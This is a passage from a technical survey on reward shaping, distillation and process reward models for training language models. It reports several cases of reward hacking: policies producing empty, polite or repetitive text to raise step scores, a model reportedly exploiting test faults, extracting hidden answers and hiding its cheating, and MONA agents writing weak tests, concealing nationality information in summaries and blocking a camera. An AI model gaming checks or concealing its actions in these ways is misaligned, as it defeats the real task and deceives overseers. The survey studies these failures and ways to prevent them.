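A particular task may need only a weaker condition. Suppose success is worth 1 and the developer adds the step scores with weight $w$. The direct method remains the best choice if $w(7.2-4.0)<1$, which requires $w$ to be below about 0.31. If the roundabout method can go on for 100 steps, its total rises to 60 and the limit on $w$ falls to about 0.018. A weight that preserves the goal for short responses may therefore fail to preserve it for long ones.

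Paying for changes in the estimated chance of success solves the problem without a limit on the weight. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and the true outcome replaces it when the response ends. The correct response then earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in total and the wrong one earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, however many steps each takes. (This is the same as paying the outcome reward at the end and setting the final potential to zero.)

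The estimates along the way can be badly wrong without changing the total reward. If the estimate for the roundabout method climbs to 0.9 over eleven steps, the model earns 0.4 for those steps but loses 0.9 on the twelfth, so the total is still −0.5. This requires using the true outcome at the end. If the estimator also judges the finished response and scores the wrong answer 0.9, the model earns +0.4 for failing. Learned step scores, which the next section covers, carry this risk if no checker corrects them.

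If shaping doesn't change the goal, its benefit has to come from faster learning. Consider an update that credits each token with its full return-to-go. With an outcome reward $R(x,y)$ and no discounting, the shaped return-to-go at prefix $c_t$ is

$$R(x,y)-\Phi(c_t).$$

The potential acts as a baseline, so shaping doesn't change the average update. A potential close to the expected outcome makes the update less noisy, but a poor one can make it noisier.

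Wiewiora proved a related result for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its estimates. The two also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. The potential therefore works like an initial guess, and a bad guess can slow learning even though it doesn't change the goal. If the estimates start too low, the time needed to find a distant goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas with optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment it grows only polynomially.

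### When teacher scores add up to the task reward

A teacher's log-ratios aren't usually designed as changes in a potential, but for one kind of teacher they are exactly that. Suppose developers train a model to maximise success minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

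The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $V^*(c)$ be the highest value of this objective that any policy can still achieve from prefix $c$. For a finished response, $V^*$ is the reward itself. Choosing the next token is then a tradeoff between reaching a valuable prefix and staying close to the reference, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(v\mid c)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid c)\,e^{(V^*(c,v)-V^*(c))/\beta}.$$

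Taking logarithms gives an identity that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive for language models:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(v\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid c)}=V^*(c,v)-V^*(c).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage for this objective, and it is also a change in potential. Adding it up over a response leaves

$$\sum_t\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)}=R(x,y)-V^*(x).$$

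The total is the task reward minus a constant for the prompt, so these token scores are dense and preserve the goal.

In the arithmetic example, suppose "multiply" and "add" are the only possible openings and the reference model writes each half the time. Suppose also that "multiply" always leads to the right answer, "add" never does, and $\beta=0.5$. The best policy then writes "multiply" with probability 0.88, and $V^*(x)$ is 0.72. The scaled log-ratio is +0.28 for "multiply" and −0.72 for "add", a difference of exactly 1, the reward for a correct answer. Every later token scores zero because the outcome is already settled and the best policy matches the reference from there on. Padding a wrong response therefore leaves its total reward at −0.72.

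On-policy distillation compares the teacher with the current student instead of the reference. If the teacher is $\pi^*$, a little algebra gives

$$\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi^*)=V^*(x)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The sequence-level reverse KL is then a rescaled measure of how far the student falls short on the teacher's own training objective. Minimising it is the same problem as reinforcement learning on outcomes with the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.05$, a student that is 2 nats from the teacher over a whole response falls only 0.1 short of the best possible value. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful guarantee at that distance. (The 0.1 includes the penalty term, so it isn't directly a loss of success.)

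It is harder to tell how many real teachers satisfy the assumption. Rafailov and colleagues show that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward. The summed log-ratios therefore always correspond to some reward, but for an arbitrary teacher that reward may be a mixture of correctness, style and habits from earlier training. The identity is most relevant when the teacher is the student's starting model after reinforcement learning on the task, as in the second experiment by Thinking Machines Lab.

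JustRL-1.5B and its student, which Li, Zuo and colleagues studied, also fit this description. With an ideal teacher, every correct response to a problem would have a higher total score than every wrong one. When they compared pairs of correct and wrong responses, the correct one scored higher in 73% of them. They averaged the scores over tokens instead of adding them, which can change the ranking, so the teacher may not account for the whole shortfall. Still, 73% is far below the 100% that the identity implies.

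Errors in the log-ratios also add up, whereas in the scheme with a true outcome at the end, a wrong estimate of a potential cancels at the next step. If a teacher's scaled log-ratios were too high by 0.001 on each token of filler, 10,000 tokens of filler would add 10 to the total reward, ten times the reward for solving the problem.

Rafailov and colleagues found signs of both promise and risk in models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learn from pairs of responses where people have marked the better one. The theory treats the log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for each token as that token's reward. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. Both errors could be identified from the token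 rewards, although the model had learned only from judgements of whole responses. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, not a measured success rate.

They then used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once and extends the most probable ones. In their theory, this is a search for high reward. GPT-4 preferred the summaries to the human-approved ones 10–15% more often when the search kept five partial responses instead of one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, even though it is known to favour long answers. They see the growing length as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward. This fits the arithmetic above, since a longer response gives the search more small errors to exploit.

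### Full returns and local updates

The telescoping argument holds only if training credits each token with its own reward and all later ones. On-policy distillation usually sets the discount to zero, which credits each token with only its own reward, so a potential that is harmless under the full return can steer the student away from the goal.

Moves A and B from the previous section show the difference. The teacher succeeds 90% of the time after A and 60% after B, while the student succeeds 10% of the time after A and 50% after B. Let the potential be the teacher's chance of success, which is 0.87 at the start, except at the end, where the potential equals the true outcome.

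| Move | Reward for the move | Average reward afterwards, if the student continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| B | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.37 |

Under the full return, B is better by 0.4, which is the difference in the student's own success. The local update compares only the immediate rewards, +0.03 for A and −0.27 for B, so it pushes the student toward A. The later reward of −0.80 corrects the teacher's overestimate, but the local update credits it only to the tokens written at that point, not to the choice of A.

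Any potential-based reward preserves the best policy under the full return. Preserving it under a local update is a stronger property, which requires the potential to give the highest value to the right next prefix at every point where the model has a choice. A potential of zero everywhere doesn't meet this requirement, because the entire outcome reward goes to the last token and a local update provides no training signal for the earlier ones.

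The optimal value function is a suitable potential. If $\Phi(c)$ is the highest chance of success that any policy can achieve from $c$, the best next token earns zero and every worse one earns a negative reward. A student that maximises the reward at each step, without looking ahead, then follows the best policy. The current policy's own chance of success also works as a potential, in a more limited way. The step reward becomes that policy's advantage, so the local update is the ordinary policy gradient for the outcome, but the potential must be re-estimated constantly as the policy changes.

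An intermediate option is to give each token credit for the next $n$ rewards, whose sum telescopes to the change in potential over those $n$ tokens. The potential then has to be accurate $n$ tokens later, when a bad choice may be easier to recognise.

For rewards that aren't potential-based, the comparison can go the other way, as in the example with two methods. Adding the same positive amount to every step's score doesn't affect any choice under a local update, but under the full return it rewards the model for taking more steps. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this problem, which they call "positive circuits", in agents trained by people who gave rewards as they watched. The trainers tended to give more positive than negative rewards, so in tasks that ended when the agent reached a goal, an agent that valued the long term could do better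 by circling and collecting rewards than by finishing.

They noticed that earlier projects with human trainers had all discounted the future more heavily than usual, apparently without recognising the pattern. One of their earlier methods used a discount factor of zero, which ignores future rewards. They argue that heavy discounting was justified for tasks with an ending, because a trainer who rewards a move for leading toward the goal has already considered the future, making the reward more like an estimate of the move's total value. Looking ahead became workable, and often successful, when they removed the ending and let the agent continue after reaching the goal.

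Their result helps explain why a discount of zero can work well in distillation even though it doesn't give the true gradient. If the teacher's score for a token already reflects what the token leads to, training can ignore later rewards, as long as the student can continue as the teacher would. But even with an ideal teacher, the potential in the log-ratio identity is the optimal value over all policies, including ones the student can't learn. If the student will never be able to finish after A, it needs the value function of the best policy it can learn, which gives A 0.1 and B 0.5.

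## Scores for each reasoning step: how they are exploited, and the case for local feedback

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. It gives developers a dense reward even when they have no stronger model to copy. Reinforcement learning then trains a model to produce whatever text scores well, and in several experiments that text was wrong, repetitive or empty.

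### What the labels mean

After each step, a typical PRM outputs a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Developers train it on solutions in which every step has a label $\hat y_t$, usually by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_t\big[\hat y_t\ln r_t+(1-\hat y_t)\ln(1-r_t)\big].$$

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for correctness from labels for value. A correctness label records whether a step is right in itself. The best-known collection is PRM800K, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), for which people marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A value label estimates the chance that a step leads to the right answer. To get one, a developer has a model continue from that step several times and counts how often it succeeds.

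A step can be correct and still get a low value label. In the earlier arithmetic example, "7 × 3 = 21" is a correct multiplication, but few continuations will reach 11. A value label also depends on which model writes the continuations, just as the value of moves A and B did, and it is noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute, so a method called OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error. In a wrong solution of 16 steps, this takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16.

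PRMs do well at choosing among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition questions. The chosen answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. According to the survey, the advantage of PRMs over outcome rewards is less clear in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

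A PRM is much less likely to be exploited when it chooses among existing answers than when its scores train a policy. The existing answers were generated to solve the problem, whereas training keeps changing the policy until it exploits the PRM's mistakes.

### From the sum to the minimum

Training on step scores usually means crediting each step with its own score plus all later ones. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a flawed response that has three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of solution. Their PRM gives negative scores to bad steps. The table shows the credit for each step before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

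| Step | Credit from the sum | Credit from a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first wrong step) | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 to 9 (solution) | −1.24 to −0.32 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

Summing the step scores makes the thinking steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely. A policy trained this way learned to think about the problem without ever solving it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. Adding some outcome rewards did not prevent the collapse.

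Their alternative, PURE, values a response by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

$$r_t^*=\frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\;r_t.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The table uses $\tau=1$, and the training runs used 0.1.

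The minimum helps because extra steps can't raise it. In the previous section's example, the roundabout method had the higher sum only because it took more steps. Its minimum is 0.6 however many steps it takes, while the direct method's is 0.8, so the direct method scores higher.

The next table gives PURE's average benchmark scores in percent, using the best checkpoint from each run. In the combined version, 800 of the 8,000 training problems had known answers, so the model also received an outcome reward on those problems.

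| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Both | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and the runs that used them reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. This is a success for dense rewards, since the step scores were not based on whether the policy's answers were right. Nearly all of the combined version's lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. Over the other four benchmarks, the three methods average between 45.3 and 46.0. Reporting the best checkpoint also leaves out what happened later in the runs.

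### Short answers, empty answers and repetition

Every run that used step scores alone eventually collapsed, even when the minimum score was used. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it can score well as the opening of a solution, and the PRM never penalises the missing remainder. Taking the minimum doesn't fix this, and it removes one incentive to continue because further good steps no longer add reward.

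The policy could also exploit the baseline by changing the number of steps. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other responses' average score per step once for each step in a response. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total score of 0.6, the one with two steps gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the one with ten steps gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The policy learned to put its whole response into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Calculating the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum response length removed this incentive.

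Outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented the empty replies in the main experiment, because an empty reply to a problem with a known answer earns no outcome reward. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, a run that included outcome rewards collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some responses that the answer checker marked correct had become long and highly repetitive. They still earned the outcome reward because the checker checked only the final answer. Withholding that reward when a detector flagged repetition helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

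Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems using only an existing PRM's scores as the reward. With a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy answer problems from AIME 2025, reworded its answers without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original model's answers averaged 0.246. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it doesn't show that the mathematics was good, since the policy still got almost every training problem wrong.

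They also tried a PRM from the Qwen team, which looks for errors, and used the lowest score in each response as the reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy responded to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is the same failure as PURE's empty replies, but with a different PRM and training algorithm.

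The experiment shows that step scores can become nearly perfect without accuracy improving. But it is a harsh test, because the model could barely solve AIME problems to begin with, and the experiment did not include a comparison with outcome rewards, which might not have raised accuracy either. PURE's students were much stronger at the start, and they did improve before they collapsed.

### Conditional reward modelling

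Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, blame such failures on step scores that have no fixed relation to the final answer. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that a solution goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was still on track before. The estimated probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$ is then

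$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

The reward for a step is $\ln(1-h(t))$, so the rewards for a response of $n$ steps add up to $\ln S(n)$, the log of its estimated chance of being correct. If each step of a five-step solution has a 2% chance of going wrong, the solution has an estimated 90% chance of being correct and a total reward of −0.10. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding a response with extra steps never raises its total.

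CRM learned from solutions labelled with the final result and, for wrong solutions, the position of the first error. When it chose among 128 answers to each problem in MATH500, accuracy was 38.2% if training had used none of the error positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them.

For reinforcement learning, they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table averages their scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

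| Reward | Without outcome reward (%) | With outcome reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| No step scores | – | 43.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, the policy began producing long, repetitive text, and its accuracy fell while the reward rose. This did not happen with CRM during the run. CRM also outperformed training on outcomes alone, but the benchmarks are too small for the exact differences to be reliable. AIME'24, for example, has only thirty problems, and the policy trained with CRM solved 13 of them without the outcome reward and ten with it.

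The theoretical support for CRM is weaker than its results. Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the step rewards from potential-based shaping, with $\ln S(t)$ as the potential. Such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the potential is the same at the end of every response. In CRM the final potential varies, and when there is no outcome reward, it determines the entire reward. The policy is therefore trained to raise the reward model's final estimate, and it can still exploit errors in that estimate.

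Using the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the reward can lead training to favor a less successful policy, even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one policy always writes solutions with a 50% chance of being right, for an average reward of −0.69. Another writes solutions with a 99% chance of being right in six cases out of ten and a 1% chance in the rest. The second policy succeeds about 60% of the time, but its average reward is lower, at −1.85.

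In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found that none of the step rewards they tried gave a useful training signal for any of three models on either of two tasks. The tasks require a model to chain together up to 15 equations or logical rules, or to recognise that the premises don't settle the question. The researchers split solutions into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit markers. They took the step rewards from another language model's judgement, the policy's uncertainty, or a rule that checked intermediate values, and tried several ways of combining these with the outcome reward.

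They give no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any of them came to succeeding. The failure of the rule-based check is still informative, because such a check is harder to fool than a learned PRM. They say the attempts failed because good step rewards are hard to design and differ from task to task.

On the equation task, outcome rewards failed too. Half of the questions had no answer, and all three models learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which scores exactly 50%. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of the model's own attempts solved the problem, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 99.3%.

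### Cheating on the outcome

A passed test or a matching answer is only a proxy for what the developer wants. A program that passes because the agent found and copied the expected outputs gets the same outcome reward as one that works.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected cheating on its software tasks more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

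METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how the cheating is scored. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

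This evaluation shows that a capable model can satisfy an automatic check without doing the task, but it doesn't show which training reward led the model to cheat. If developers had used the same checks for training, undetected cheating would have earned the full reward, and reinforcement learning would have made every step leading to it more likely.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent that works for hours has more chances to influence the check, and a developer who sees only the result knows less about how the agent got it. Reinforcement learning discovers long strategies, both useful ones and cheats, by crediting early steps with later success.

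### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun explain why their research organisation, Ought, preferred systems built from steps that people can understand and check over systems optimised end to end for a final result. They treat the difference as a matter of degree.

They argue that in the short term, supervising the process makes AI useful where outcomes aren't available, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Nobody can grade a forecast for 2050 today, but a reviewer can check whether it uses a sensible base rate and correct arithmetic. For such tasks, step rewards may be the only ones available, so the fact that outcome rewards work better where they exist isn't a reason to reject step rewards.

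Ought's long-term argument is that supervising each step is safer. A powerful system trained on a measured outcome might learn to game the measurement, with catastrophic results. If people supervise each step and training rewards only the steps they approve, the system has less incentive to produce results that only look good. Ought credits most of these ideas to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

Ought also published the argument on the forum LessWrong, where one objection was that human supervision is limited and may be better used to specify the outcome more precisely than to improve a complicated process. Which is better probably depends on the task. A better test suite helps a lot when the goal is a working program, but there is no comparable way to specify a good forecast.

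The argument also depends on someone understanding the steps. A PRM only approximates that person's judgement, and the empty replies show how badly the approximation can fail when a model is trained on its scores. A teacher's token probabilities are even further from what Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind, because they involve no judgement about whether a step is acceptable.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

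Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An agent takes a step, which may be a whole document or program, and an overseer scores how good that step looks as preparation for what should follow. Training credits the step with its immediate reward and this approval, and with nothing that happens later:

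$$\text{ordinary credit}=\sum_{u\ge t}r_u,\qquad\text{MONA credit}=r_t+\text{approval}_t.$$

This amounts to a discount factor of zero between steps, the same choice that Thinking Machines Lab made between tokens. The overseer's score for each step therefore has to account for that step's later effects.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes those tests. Thorough tests are harder to pass, and the overseer can barely tell that they are better.

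| Tests | Approval | Chance that the program passes | Ordinary credit, with approval added | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With ordinary training, the model learns to write weak tests even when the reward includes the overseer's approval. With MONA, it learns to write thorough tests from the same approval scores, because weak tests get no credit for being easier to pass later. The overseer doesn't need to discover the trick, as long as it doesn't prefer the step that makes the trick possible.

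In one of the paper's experiments, a language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were too easy, so its measured reward rose while the real quality of its programs, judged by separate tests, got worse. Training with MONA avoided this. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries, with a reward that reflected biased past decisions. Ordinary training taught it to hide information about the applicant's nationality in the summaries, and MONA did not. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera to collect reward for moving more boxes than it should. The MONA agent moved the one box it was supposed to.

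These experiments are small, two of them with only two steps, and the researchers designed each one to contain a tempting multi-step cheat. The results demonstrate the mechanism well, but they don't show how often it matters in ordinary training or how well human overseers would judge the steps of a long project.

MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary ones, but much of the difference came from cheating by the ordinary agents, which the method is meant to prevent. The more serious drawback is that a MONA agent can't learn a good strategy whose early steps the overseer fails to appreciate. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover a strange opening move in a game because the move eventually wins, but under MONA the move has to look good to the overseer when the agent makes it. Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on the results the agent achieved could bring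 the cheating back, so a developer can't simply recover the lost performance that way.

### Avoiding bad plans and completing the task

The argument for MONA is about which plans a model learns, but a model with no unwanted plans can still fail at the task. An expert overseer judging the earlier moves A and B may approve of A because the expert can usually finish it, even though the student usually can't. The student then learns to play A, and its later failures never count against that choice. Reinforcement learning on outcomes would find B. An overseer could also approve of B, but would need to know what this particular student can finish.

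On-policy distillation uses a short-sighted update, as MONA does, but is not necessarily as safe. If outcome rewards taught the teacher to copy hidden answers, the teacher gives high probability to each step of the copying, and a student that matches it will also cheat. A PRM trained on the success rate of continuations has a similar weakness. If some continuations pass the check by cheating, the steps that set up the cheat are labelled as high-value, and even a completely local update will reinforce them. Human correctness labels avoid this particular problem if the labellers recognise those steps as wrong.

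## Joining teacher guidance to the task outcome

Outcome rewards don't show which tokens mattered, and a teacher's token scores don't depend on whether the student succeeded. DistIL, top-*K* matching and curricula over turns improve the teacher's signal without adding the outcome to the objective. OG-OPD instead replays a few turns to find where the teacher's action helps. Other methods use both the outcome reward and the teacher's scores in every update.

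Most of them take the outcome signal from GRPO. The student writes a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, a checker gives each a reward $R_i$, and every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. In a group of 16 with half the responses correct, tokens in correct responses get +0.97 and the rest get −0.97. A single correct response among 16 gets +3.75, the largest value possible. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

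### Adding the two signals

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. With $k_t$ as the log of the student's probability for a token divided by the teacher's, the credit for the token is

$$A_i-\lambda k_t.$$

Suppose a correct response in the half-correct group begins with a word to which the student gives probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.001. Then $k_t$ is 6.2. With $\lambda=1$, the credit is 0.97 − 6.2 = −5.2, so the update makes the word less likely even though the response was correct. The teacher's low probability may only reflect a difference in phrasing. The credit is positive only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.16.

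Gaps this large do occur. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) found in *DiffGate* that 2–9% of the tokens their teacher scored early in training had a gap above 2 nats, and that the largest gap in a training step was 6–15 nats. A small $\lambda$ keeps such tokens from dominating, but it also weakens the useful guidance. At $\lambda=0.02$, a token to which the teacher assigns half the probability that the student does would lose only 0.014.

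In theory, maximising the weighted sum can produce a student that succeeds more often than its teacher. If training maximised the success rate minus $\lambda$ times the reverse KL over whole responses, the best policy would give each response a probability proportional to $\pi_T(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$. This is the result for KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reference model. If the teacher succeeded 30% of the time, the student would succeed 54% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and almost always at $\lambda=0.1$. Actual training uses local teacher scores and rescaled advantages, so this result is only a guide.

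*MemOPD* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a weighted sum to agents that search Wikipedia over many turns. Its outcome signal comes from PPO, an algorithm that learns to predict the final reward from each position and uses the predictions to spread credit over the episode. It adds the teacher's full reverse KL with $\lambda=0.02$. The student has 3 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion.

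After each search, these agents keep their memory compact by retaining part of what they wrote, adding the new search result and dropping the older text. If the training software joins all the turns into one transcript, the teacher scores each action using a different input from the one the student had. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that, after the first memory update, this changed the teacher's most likely token at almost 19% of positions. MemOPD avoids this by recording the exact input to every turn and having the teacher score each action from that input.

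Training used tasks that combine two questions, and testing used tasks that combine two, eight or sixteen. The score for each task is the sum of the F1 scores for its questions, where F1 measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Training | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.61 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Imitation, then MemOPD | 0.92 | 2.51 | 2.83 |
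| Highest possible score | 2 | 8 | 16 |

MemOPD's headline result is a 416% improvement over PPO on the 16-question tasks. That baseline is very low because PPO had made the student much worse at these tasks than it was before reinforcement learning. Compared with imitation alone, MemOPD roughly doubled the score. On the two-question tasks used for training, it improved on PPO by 14%. The most natural reading is that PPO taught the student habits that suit short tasks, and that the teacher's term stopped the student from losing more general skills.

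In a separate control on the two-question tasks, having the teacher score actions from the joined transcript raised F1 by 5.6% over PPO, and giving it the correct inputs instead added another 7.0%. Liu, Ye and colleagues did not train a student with the teacher's scores alone, so the experiment does not show how much the outcome reward adds to those scores. The method needs an extra forward pass through the teacher. Packing the turns together made the student's part of the training computation up to 1.63 times as fast as processing each turn separately.

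### Guidance only for failed rollouts

DiffGate uses the task outcome to select which responses the teacher corrects. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh first tested whether the teacher's disagreement alone was enough to select them. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

| Problems | Disagreement, correct responses | Disagreement, wrong responses | AUC |
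|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| DeepMath | 0.188 | 0.184 | 0.49 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.60 |

In mathematics, the average disagreement, measured in nats per token, did not indicate whether a response was correct. Li, Zuo and colleagues had found that average teacher scores ranked correct responses above wrong ones about three quarters of the time, so the result probably depends on the models and on how one measures disagreement.

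If $p$ is the share of the group that succeeded, DiffGate's credit for a token is

$$A_i+\lambda\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\,(1-R_i)\cdot 2\,\frac{\pi_T-\pi_S}{\pi_T+\pi_S}.$$

Here $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. The last factor replaces the log-ratio and stays between −2 and 2. The factor $1-R_i$ removes the teacher's signal from correct responses, and $(1-p)^\gamma$ gives that signal more weight on prompts that the student usually fails. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

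| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight of the teacher on wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 0.75 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | – | – |

When four of sixteen responses are correct, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the other twelve. DiffGate instead raises the probability of a token in those twelve if the teacher's probability for it is more than about 2.2 times the student's.

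The next table gives average accuracy in percent. The weighted sum uses $\lambda=1$ and raw log-ratios on every response.

| Training | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 12.0 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 43.2 |
| GRPO | 14.2 | 21.4 | 31.3 | 43.4 |
| Weighted sum | 13.5 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 42.0 |
| DiffGate | 13.7 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 45.2 |

DiffGate beat GRPO on code but not on mathematics. However, it led GRPO in all four settings, by 1.1 to 5.7 points, on the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. GRPO had made the larger mathematics student's choices nearly deterministic, so its attempts varied little.

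The weighted sum came within 0.2 points of DiffGate on mathematics, despite the danger from large gaps. Limiting the size of the teacher's term while still applying it to every response lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.6 and 0.8 points. In these experiments, then, the evidence for gating comes mainly from code. This fits the method's motivation, because near the end of training about 20% of the smaller student's code prompts still produced groups of sixteen failures, while such groups became rare in mathematics.

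A test with smaller groups supports the same explanation. With four responses per prompt instead of sixteen, more groups fail completely. This change lowered GRPO's score by an average of 1.9 points and DiffGate's by 1.2. On mathematics with the smaller student, DiffGate moved from slightly behind GRPO to 1.2 points ahead.

DiffGate relies on the teacher most for the hardest problems, where the teacher is least reliable. Given 16 attempts per problem, the teacher solved only 42–50% of the code problems that the untrained student never solved in 16 attempts, compared with at least 94% of easier problems. The larger student solved more of these hardest problems with DiffGate than with GRPO, but the smaller one solved slightly fewer.

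Teacher guidance also protected skills outside the training domain. After mathematics training with GRPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on science questions fell from 27.5% to 14.3%. With DiffGate it was 39.2%, and with plain OPD 36.7%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the gate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their teacher was a privileged copy of the student, while DiffGate's is a larger model with broader abilities.

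### Guidance only for successful rollouts

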